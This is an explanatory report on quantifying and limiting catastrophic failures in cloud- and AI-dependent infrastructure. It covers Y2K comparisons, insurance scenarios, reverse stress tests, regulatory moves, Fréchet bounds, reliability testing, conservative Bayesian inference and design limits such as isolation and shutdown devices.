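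The year 2000 problem is a reason to be cautious about theories in which AI failures spread everywhere, but it is only one case. Thomas also warned in 2017 that supply chains had since become more tightly coupled, and that many systems now relied on the same software components and encryption.

A forecast of an unprecedented failure is more useful if it gives separate probabilities for what will happen with and without repairs. A forecaster could be right that an unrepaired fault would cause a disaster, but wrong about how many people would repair it.

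Y2K differs from the AI risks in several ways that affect how far its quiet ending should reassure anyone.

| Feature | Y2K | AI-integrated infrastructure | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Known decades ahead | Usually unknown | The record is obsolete |
| Mechanism | Known | Known for data-centre disconnections, but not for most model errors | The record is obsolete, for shared models |
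| Testing | Set the clock forward | Practical for voltage dips, incomplete for models | Redundancy and monitoring, for data centres |
| Adaptation | Years to repair an unchanging fault | Fast repairs, but models and attackers change | Redundancy and monitoring, for accidents |
| Early indicators | Many small failures | Some for data centres, few for shared models | The record still guides, if it includes small failures |

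The fixed date forced company boards to act, and auditors demanded evidence that they had. AI faults rarely come with a deadline, so companies may put off looking for them. However, without a common date, separate faults are less likely to appear on the same day, unless one update reaches every user of a model at once.

Engineers could look for Y2K faults by searching programs for dates. They have no similar way to list the inputs on which an AI model will fail. The disconnection of data centres after several voltage dips is much more like Y2K, because engineers know the cause, can reproduce the disconnection in a test and can change the settings.

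The way organisations adapted to the year 2000 problem is encouraging for people who trust redundancy and monitoring. Software suppliers in the 1990s protected customers who did nothing themselves, and a developer who corrects a widely used AI model can likewise protect thousands of organisations. But the suppliers had years to fix a fault that stayed the same, whereas a new version of an AI model can introduce new faults, and an automated decision may leave only seconds to respond.

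Early failures are useful only if analysts record how serious they are. In a group of 128 large American companies, the share with Y2K problems rose from 7% in December 1997 to 37% in March 1998, according to the U.S. Senate report. Someone who extended that trend without looking at severity would have expected a catastrophe. Events involving data centres have also grown in size, which is a stronger warning. A flaw in a shared AI model might give no such warning if its first failure stopped every organisation using it.

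## Scenarios and reverse stress tests in place of a record

Some planners now assume the worst failure has happened, work out what it would do, and check whether they would survive, rather than asking how likely it is. Bailey's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) describes the Bank of England's approach to operational failures as "already predicated on the assumption of disruption".

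A scenario gives the loss *if* a particular event happens. It is not a bound in any of the three senses, because a worse event may be possible and nobody has estimated the probability of this one.

### Working forward from an event

In scenario analysis, a planner specifies an event in detail, lists who would lose service, and estimates what each day without service would cost them. The planner then subtracts the losses that backups would prevent and compares the result with the money available.

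*Cloud Down* (2018), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide, estimates the losses if one of the three largest cloud providers went offline in the United States for three to six days. Financial Tribune reports estimated total losses of $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion, or about a fifth. Insurance Journal's *$19 Billion in Potential Losses from Cloud Services Failure Mostly Uninsured* (2018) reports a wider range of $5.3 billion to $19 billion, which probably includes the uncertainty around those estimates.

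The result depends heavily on how the analyst converts days of outage into money. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's study assumed a company loses 1/365 of its yearly turnover for each day of interruption, counting only its online business. Lopez and Nkameni object that a factory may also stop if its staff can't open their digital tools. The method also leaves out harm to other companies. PropertyCasualty360's *Top cloud service provider's failure could cost U.S. economy $15 billion* (2018) puts losses in finance and insurance at $447 million, about 3% of the total, which seems low for a sector that handles payments for all the others.

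Lloyd's published two other well-known scenarios with researchers at the University of Cambridge. In *Business Blackout* (2015), malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. In a 2023 study, an attack on a major payments system disrupts businesses around the world.

| Scenario | Assumed event | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Blackout, 2015 | 93 million people lose power, some for weeks | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | $21 billion to $71 billion |
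| Cloud Down, 2018 | A top-three cloud provider is offline for three to six days | $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion | $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion |
| Payments attack, 2023 | A major payments system is compromised | $3.5 trillion over five years | – |

The payments attack is more than 200 times as costly as the cloud failure, but much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The 2023 figure for the payments attack counts lost economic output worldwide over five years, while the 2018 figure for the cloud failure counts American businesses' losses from a single outage.

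### Working back from collapse

In a reverse stress test, the planner starts from the collapse of the organisation and looks for events that could cause it. British regulators began to require these tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

An imaginary bank runs all its systems on one cloud provider. It uses one AI model, from a different supplier, to check payments for fraud and answer customers' questions.

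The managers first define collapse. They estimate that for every day without payments, customers will withdraw 5% of their deposits as soon as service returns. The bank has enough cash to pay out 15%, so it can survive three days without payments.

Next they list what a payment needs: the cloud and the AI model. The model is needed because the bank doesn't release money without a fraud check. If the model fails, the bank also loses its main way of reassuring customers.

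Then they add up the recovery time. After a cloud outage, staff need 24 hours to reconcile the accounts and another 24 to clear the queue of unchecked payments. That leaves 24 of the 72 hours, so any cloud outage longer than that would ruin the bank. Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 lasted almost 24 hours.

The managers also find two ways the bank could collapse while the cloud is working. The model's developer might withdraw it because of a serious flaw, and the bank would need five days to test a replacement. Or the model might keep running but approve fraudulent payments. If these payments cost the bank £20 million a day and it can absorb £200 million in losses, staff have ten days to notice.

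Finally, they look for a cheap change that helps in several of these cases. Suppose the bank keeps a simple fraud check that uses fixed rules instead of AI. Small payments could then continue if the developer withdrew the model. The simple check could also clear most of the queue at once after a cloud outage, so the bank could survive an outage of nearly 48 hours instead of 24. Comparing the results of the two checks every day would help staff notice if the model started to approve fraud.

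This analysis doesn't require the probability of a cloud outage, but it does rely on a guess about how fast customers would withdraw their deposits. If they withdrew 10% of deposits for each day without payments, the bank could survive only 36 hours. Recovery alone takes 48 hours, so even a brief cloud outage would ruin the bank unless its managers sped up recovery.

### When every customer claims at once

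An insurer that covers many companies against cloud outages has a similar problem, because one failure could affect a large share of its customers. Lopez and Nkameni model this with two regimes. In the ordinary regime, customers have separate interruptions at different times, and premiums cover the claims. In the stressed regime, one provider fails and every customer who uses it loses service for the same length of time. They do not estimate the probability of the stressed regime because they consider it impossible to assess accurately.

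Their formula for a customer's loss has three stages. At first the customer loses the full daily cost, a. After U days a backup starts and reduces the daily loss to a fraction b of that cost. The provider restores service after T days, and the remaining loss then shrinks steadily to zero over V days of recovery. If the backup starts before the outage ends, the loss is

L = a × [T − (1 − b)(T − U)] + a × b × V / 2

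If there is no backup, or it starts too late, the loss is

L = a × T + a × V / 2

Suppose an outage lasts three days and costs a company £10,000 a day. A backup starts after one day and cuts the daily loss to £4,000, so the company loses £18,000 during the outage. Recovery takes two more days, with losses averaging half the previous daily rate, which adds £4,000 and brings the total to £22,000. Without the backup, the total would be £40,000. But the backup may not survive the outage. In 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre belonging to the French company OVHcloud, and some customers lost their backups too because these were in the same building.

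Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 such companies, each with a 5% chance a year of an interruption like this. In the ordinary regime it can expect about 50 claims, costing £1.1 million, and will rarely get more than 70. The table compares this with the stressed regime for two ways of spreading the companies over five cloud providers. The last column extends the paper's model to an equally long failure of one AI model that all 1,000 companies need.

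| Customers per provider | Expected ordinary claims | Largest provider fails | Shared AI model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 100, 100, 100, 100 | £1.1 million | £13.2 million | £22 million |
| 200 each | £1.1 million | £4.4 million | £22 million |

Spreading customers evenly cuts the largest loss from a cloud failure by two-thirds. It doesn't change the expected loss from such failures if every provider is equally likely to fail, because the insurer trades a rare large loss for more frequent smaller ones. It also doesn't protect against the failure of a shared model.

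Lopez and Nkameni's illustration has 5,000 small and medium-sized companies and five providers, with outages that last two days on average. A fifth of the companies have no usable backup. In one version, the average loss was about €5,300 when a backup started in time and €6,200 when it did not. This comparison understates the benefit of backups, because they had time to start mainly in long outages. The outages in which a backup started lasted 2.8 days on average, and by the formula the average loss would have been about €9,800 without one.

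The researchers then calculated the best mix of providers for the insurer, meaning the one that minimises a combination of the ordinary variation in claims and the losses in the stressed regime for a chosen level of expected claims. They assume that premiums are proportional to expected claims, so higher expected claims mean more profit. The best mix was uneven. In most versions, the largest share went to the least reliable provider, which had an 81% yearly chance of interrupting a given customer, because its users paid the highest premiums. When the insurer aimed for higher profits, some of the safer providers dropped out of the mix.

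The method can miss the danger of a very large failure because it adds up the stressed losses from all five providers instead of looking at the worst one. In the table above, they total £22 million for both ways of spreading customers. The paper's guideline allows a total of five times the insurer's capital, so an insurer with £5 million of capital would meet it in both cases. But in the first case, the failure of the largest provider would cost £13.2 million and bankrupt the insurer. The part of the method that limits ordinary variation does favour an even spread, but a separate limit on the loss from each provider would be safer.

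The model also divides each company's cloud-dependent work among providers, so that the shares add up to 100%. This works for a company that keeps half its work with Amazon and half with Google, but not for the imaginary bank, whose payments all need both the cloud and the AI model. Lopez and Nkameni acknowledge that their inputs are assumptions, many based on the Lloyd's report, because reliable data on very large cloud failures are scarce.

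### What regulators require

EIOPA, the European Union's insurance regulator, published principles for cyber stress tests in 2023 and named cloud outage as one of the main scenarios. Its framework separates the failure of an insurer's own systems from the claims it would receive if its customers' systems failed, though a cloud outage could cause both at once.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to test their systems and plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier. It also lets regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. Regulators have named 19 such suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

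The UK was slower to use similar powers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee told regulators to stop waiting to see what AI would do. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted AI-specific stress tests to prepare companies for market shocks caused by automated systems. It also asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", a status that lets regulators supervise them.

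Breeden replied for the Bank of England in April that it was not taking a "wait and see" approach. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, but she did not promise a separate AI test. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, was more critical of the Treasury, complaining that its powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

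In July the Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Regulators can now gather information from them and make rules for the services they provide to the financial sector, as the government explains in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). The four must also run resilience tests and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that mainly develops AI models, although the Treasury can add others.

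The Bank of England's main test is voluntary. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* says that the 2026 round, which began in April, covers disruption at a cloud provider, and the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. The next round will include the most advanced AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding companies expected these models' hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

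Bailey's letter explains the Bank's thinking through three scenarios for AI-enabled attacks, which depend on how quickly companies fix weaknesses, how the technology develops and how soon attackers get the best models. Companies must prepare for "severe but plausible" scenarios. Bailey concludes that AI makes these scenarios more severe, and that tests should put more weight on several companies failing at once.

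The Bank has made less progress on market shocks, the committee's original concern. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering AI as one option for its next test of the whole financial system but had not decided. The G7 countries have approved practice drills for AI-enabled attacks on banks. The planned scenarios closely resemble the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026).

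### Scenarios compared with later events

Past scenarios have often matched later events in kind but not in size. *Business Blackout* described a cyberattack on a power grid that left 93 million people without electricity. Five months after it was published, the first cyberattack on Ukraine's grid cut off only about 225,000 customers.

*Cloud Down* listed the bombing of data centres as a possible cause of a cloud outage, and in March 2026 drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. But eWeek's *Cloud Outage Could Cause $19 Billion in Losses, Lloyd's Estimates* reports that the study listed more than 30 ways for a provider to fail, and a list that long is likely to include the cause of almost any later outage. The study's assumed outage duration is a stricter test, and so far real outages have been much shorter. Amazon's outage in October 2025 lasted less than 15 hours and probably cost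 insurers about $40 million, less than 3% of the lowest central estimate in *Cloud Down*. That doesn't show that the scenario was too severe, because *Cloud Down* never stated how often such an outage would happen.

British regulators chose the loss of a global cloud provider as the scenario for their 2026 test, which the financial industry rehearsed in October. Google's London outage on 20 October, which began in a single zone, was a smaller failure of the same kind. Customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those who reported problems (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*). The scenario was well chosen, but the banks may also have needed a milder one, because a company that concentrates on the loss of a whole provider may not notice that it can't cope with the loss of one zone.

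These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the scenarios that came true. None of the three Lloyd's scenarios resembles the voltage dips that made Virginia's data centres disconnect from the grid simultaneously. A fair assessment would compare all the scenarios an organisation published in, say, 2020 with all the major failures since then, and count the failures that had no matching scenario.

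A scenario can be useful even if it never happens. The Bank's 2022 test, in which a disruption corrupted payment data, showed that banks should prepare both to make payments another way and to reduce the harm to customers, for instance by offering credit. YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026) reports that companies' plans failed in a simulated attack on cables and satellites, after which the head of the FCA said in December 2026 that Britain was not ready for attacks that combine hacking with physical sabotage. An outage record could not have revealed that weakness before a real attack.

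### Imagination, severity and missing probabilities

Critics of scenario analysis say planners can only prepare for events they think of. Reverse stress tests reduce this problem, because the imaginary bank needs a plan for 24 hours without its cloud provider whether the cause is a drone, a software bug or something new. But the planner still has to know what each service depends on. Before October 2025, few Amazon Redshift customers could have known that their queries in other regions relied on software in Virginia.

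Whoever writes a scenario also chooses how severe it is, and a company that writes its own has a reason to choose one it can pass. The phrase "severe but plausible" doesn't specify a level of severity. Regulators can reduce the temptation by giving every company the same scenario. They could also ask each company to report the shortest outage that would ruin it. That is harder to manipulate than a pass or fail, although a bank that underestimates customers' withdrawals would still look safer than it is.

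The most serious practical difficulty is that companies cannot use scenarios without probabilities to rank their spending. Suppose a company can spend £1 million a year to prevent either a loss of £100 million or a loss of £500 million. If the smaller loss has a 5% chance of happening each year and the larger one 0.1%, preventing the smaller one saves £5 million a year on average, while preventing the larger one saves only £500,000.

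A partial solution is to calculate how much a safeguard would have to lower the chance of a failure to justify its cost. Suppose the bank's collapse would cost its owners £1 billion, and the simple fraud check costs £2 million a year. The check is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of collapse by at least 0.2 percentage points. Running a full copy of the bank on a second cloud would cost far more. In Insurance Journal (2021), the consultant Mark Corns said replicating a service this way "doubles your cost". If the extra cost were £40 million a year, the copy would have to lower the yearly chance of collapse by at least four percentage points.

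There are cheaper options in between. Bailey suggests that banks might need a "stand-in facility" that provides only a minimum level of service. The British bank Monzo has already built a separate backup bank (Neely, 2026, *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*).

Past outages can help with this choice. The reverse stress test showed that the imaginary bank needs to know how often its cloud provider fails for more than 24 hours. Pooled records from several providers might give a rough answer, because outages of nearly that length have already happened. Those records would not help the bank estimate how often a developer will suddenly withdraw an AI model that thousands of companies use, so the managers would have to rely on judgement for that risk.

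## Limits that can be calculated without a failure record

Planners with no record of large failures can still calculate some limits from a network's size, the rules of probability or the way engineers built a system. Most of these calculations depend on a figure that someone must assume or measure.

### Everyone, for as long as possible

The simplest absolute maximum is the number of customers multiplied by the longest time they could be without service. Ahmad and Dobson consider a total blackout lasting a 31-day month, and calculate the cost per customer by multiplying its 744 hours by the average cost to a customer of an hour without power. At one utility that hourly cost was $323, so the maximum is about $240,000 per customer, nearly 70 times the figure for the costliest event in its records.

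The number of customers is known, but the one-month duration is a guess. Ahmad and Dobson note that the same limit would fit a blackout of half the customers for two months. Most of Puerto Rico had no power for more than a month after Hurricane Maria in 2017, so longer failures are possible. The table shows how much the assumed duration matters at that utility. The last column assumes that the utility's power-law tail (α = 0.75) continues up to the maximum.

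| Longest possible blackout | Maximum cost per customer | Average cost of a large event per customer |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $54,000 | $81 |
| One month | $240,000 | $121 |
| One year | $2.8 million | $230 |

The maximum grows in proportion to the duration. The average grows more slowly but nearly triples from the first row to the last, even though the outage record stays the same.

An AI model's outage may have no maximum length, because the developer could withdraw the model permanently. The useful figure is then the time customers would need to switch to another model, which they can measure in a drill.

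### Average losses when the maximum is known

Even when the maximum is known, the average loss depends on the shape of the curve just below it, where there are no data. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, proposed a way to fill this gap. They convert each loss y into a new quantity z that has no upper limit:

z = L − H ln[(H − y) / (H − L)]

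Here L is the smallest loss in the tail and H is the maximum. For the electricity company, L is 10,000 customers and H is three million. The transformation raises an outage of 300,000 customers only slightly, to 316,000, but it raises one of 2.9 million to 10.2 million and makes a total blackout infinite. The analyst fits an ordinary heavy-tailed distribution to the transformed losses, z, and converts the result back into customers. This gives a finite average, which Taleb and Cirillo call the "shadow mean".

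With the company's power law (α = 1 and one outage a year), the shadow mean is about 61,000 customers a year. Cutting the curve off at three million and rescaling it gives 57,000. Counting every outage above that size as a total blackout gives 67,000, the figure calculated at the start. The three results are close because each method follows the power law almost to the maximum.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to pandemics, with the world's population as the maximum. In *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), Corral replied that nothing justifies their formula over many others. Corral kept their tail index of 0.617, tried several ways of ending the curve, and got average death tolls from 2.6 million to 26 million for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb's formula gave the highest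 figure. It also makes epidemics that kill nearly everyone more likely than slightly smaller ones, which Corral considers unphysical.

Corral recommends using other measures of risk instead of the average, as Ahmad and Dobson do for blackouts. An insurer that needs an average could calculate one for each of several plausible endings and report the range.

### When nobody knows how failures are linked

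Suppose a company can run its service on any of three cloud providers, and each is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, all three are down together one billionth of the time, or about 0.03 seconds a year. If their failures are linked in some unknown way, all three could be down together for up to 0.1% of the time. It can't be more, because the providers are never all down while one of them is working. This is the Fréchet bound, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

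P(all fail) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that each provider is down. The bound holds for any pattern of shared faults, but the individual rates still come from outage records. If a new kind of fault raises those rates, the bound rises too.

In the worst case, three providers are no better than one. A beta factor would give a figure between the two extremes, if the company knew its value. Even a little information about joint failures can lower the worst-case limit. If monitoring shows that two of the providers are down together at most 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year, then all three are down together for no longer than that.

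Dependence between failures matters much less when a service needs every part to work. If it needs three parts that are each down 0.1% of the time, it is down for at most 0.3% of the time however the failures are linked, and for 0.2997% if they are independent. This limit is useful only when the parts are reliable. A chain of four AI agents that each fail on a quarter of tasks could fail on every task.

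In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how strongly such failures are linked, using 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing that model from a different company made no further significant difference.

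The researchers then calculated the lowest reliability consistent with their measurements of how agents succeed and fail together. For one chain of four agents, using fourteen measured quantities instead of ten raised the success rate they could guarantee from 25% to 41%. They also proved that fitting a standard model of dependence can be worse than using no model, because the margin of error shrinks around the model's answer as data accumulate, even if that answer is wrong.

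The worst case for total losses can occur when services fail in different years rather than all at once. Suppose an insurer covers two services, each with a 0.6% chance a year of a £100 million loss, and wants to know the smallest loss that it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. If the services always fail together, the chance of any loss is 0.6%, so the answer is zero. If they never fail in the same year, the chance is 1.2% and the answer is £100 million. *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025) points out that for most loss distributions, researchers can only put limits on this worst case. The expected total loss is simpler, because it is the sum of the services' expected losses however the failures are linked.

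All these calculations are related to distributionally robust methods, which find the worst result over every probability distribution that fits the stated information. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) uses this approach when analysts can't justify a particular model of dependence. A simpler example needs only an average. If a service loses at most £1 million a year on average, its chance of losing £100 million or more in a year is at most 1%, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above £1 million. This holds for any distribution of losses, but if the distribution has a heavy tail, nobody can estimate its average well from a record. Other versions of the method consider every distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded one. They protect against small errors in curve fitting, but not against a new type of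 failure that puts the true distribution outside that distance.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

A company could try to generate its own failure record by testing a system before using it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails about once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years.

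Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 but only one chance in a million of lasting another billion. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. Such targets are not excessive, because at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years.

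Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated how one program's reliability improved as researchers removed its bugs. Reaching the reliability target would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. A developer's good reputation also adds little assurance. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has worked on ten projects out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should still assume a one-in-twelve chance that it will fail on the next.

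According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the strictest safety rating, but acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate extreme reliability.

Mathematical proofs can provide assurance about software before a failure record has built up. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but knew of no case where one had. AI has since made proofs practical for much more software, although a proof still covers only what someone has specified.

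Testing works better for systems that act rarely, because engineers can run the tests much faster than real events occur. At a tenth of a second per test, showing that a system meets Butler and Finelli's target takes over a million years if it receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years if it receives one a day. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to test and that someone has to check every answer. Even so, engineers can test an emergency shutdown far more thoroughly than the AI system it is meant to stop.

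### Conservative Bayesian inference

Fewer tests may be enough if engineers also have other evidence, such as a proof about a simple safety system. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine that evidence with test results. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, and update it with the results. But engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, so they fill the gaps with assumptions. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions.

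Conservative Bayesian inference starts with only the beliefs that engineers can justify, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a self-driving car. Before road tests, the car's engineers are 90% confident that it will cause at most 1.09 deaths per ten billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. They want to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

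In the worst prior, the 90% sits exactly at the engineers' target. The other 10% sits just above the human death rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is safe enough are

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((p − ε)n)

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so n is ln(19/9) / (p − ε), or about 69 million miles. RAND's classical method, which ignores prior evidence, gave 275 million. If the engineers had been only 10% confident beforehand, they would need 476 million.

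Most of the reduction in test miles therefore comes from the initial 90% confidence, which someone has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system that contains no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Road tests without a death can never support a claim stricter than the engineers' target. After one death, the method also requires far more driving than the classical method to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, at 3.9 billion miles compared with 243 million.

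Software updates also require more test driving. If the developer installs a new version after the car has completed its 69 million miles, engineers who are 99% confident that it is no worse need another 19 million miles to make the same claim about it. If they are only 80% confident, they need 170 million, more than the first version required. For AI models that change every few months, evidence from old versions may be of little use unless developers can show that each update is safe.

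Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior which is cautious for one question can be too optimistic for another. For example, the prior that gives the most pessimistic limit on the failure rate does not give the most pessimistic chance of surviving the next 1,000 uses.

Poor records can also make a cautious method unsafe. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can fail either by stopping a car needlessly or by missing a hazard. In one example, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring confidence then took about ten trillion more correct decisions if the analysis distinguished the two types of failure, but about a thousandth as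 many if it did not. With weaker prior evidence about each type, no number of correct decisions was enough.

They also allowed for doubt about whether the monitor's successes were independent. Confidence in the monitor rose at first as successes accumulated, but eventually fell towards zero, because a very long run without failure may only mean that conditions stayed easy. The same applies to a power grid or payment system that has had a few calm years with AI. Its operator would need to record how demanding the conditions were, as well as how many decisions succeeded.

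### Limits built into the design

Engineers can also change a system so that a limit holds. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that a life-critical system should have few interacting parts, and that the parts' failures should affect one another in simple ways, because otherwise nobody can calculate the system's reliability accurately.

Isolation limits how many customers one fault can reach. Suppose a payment company divides 12 million customers into 12 equal groups, each with its own servers, data and settings. A fault in one group then affects at most a million people. Engineers must verify that nothing can carry a fault between groups, such as a shared login service, an update that reaches every group at once, or software that moves traffic from a failing group to healthy ones. They can test this by deliberately breaking one group and watching the others. Isolation sometimes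 fails, as it did in Microsoft's outage of November 2026. If the company has one serious fault a year and isolation fails 1% of the time, there is a 1% chance each year of an outage that affects more than a million people, and it could affect all 12 million.

A cap on dependence limits how much activity relies on one supplier. A regulator could bar any company from processing more than 20% of a country's payments, so that no single company's failure would stop more than that. But if two companies at the limit use the same AI model to check for fraud, a fault in the model could stop 40% of payments. The regulator therefore has to identify each company's suppliers and check again whenever contracts change.

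Manual fallback reduces the loss after the AI has failed. If staff can handle 30% of payments by hand, a failure of the AI stops at most 70%. To verify this, the company should switch the AI off on a busy day and rely on whichever staff are working, not its most experienced people. The manual process must not need the same network or login system as the AI. The company should repeat the drill because people lose skills they don't use.

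A tested shutdown device limits how long a faulty system can do harm. If a trading program can lose at most £1 million a second and a separate device stops it within five seconds, the loss is at most £5 million. Engineers must verify both numbers, including the device's speed under heavy load, and confirm that the program can't override the device. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the device fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The tests must resemble real emergencies, including ones in which the trading program is behaving strangely.

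Shutting a system down must also be safe for everything connected to it, as the disconnection of Virginia's data centres showed. Before many sites adopt the same shutdown rule, engineers should calculate what would happen if they all shut down at once.
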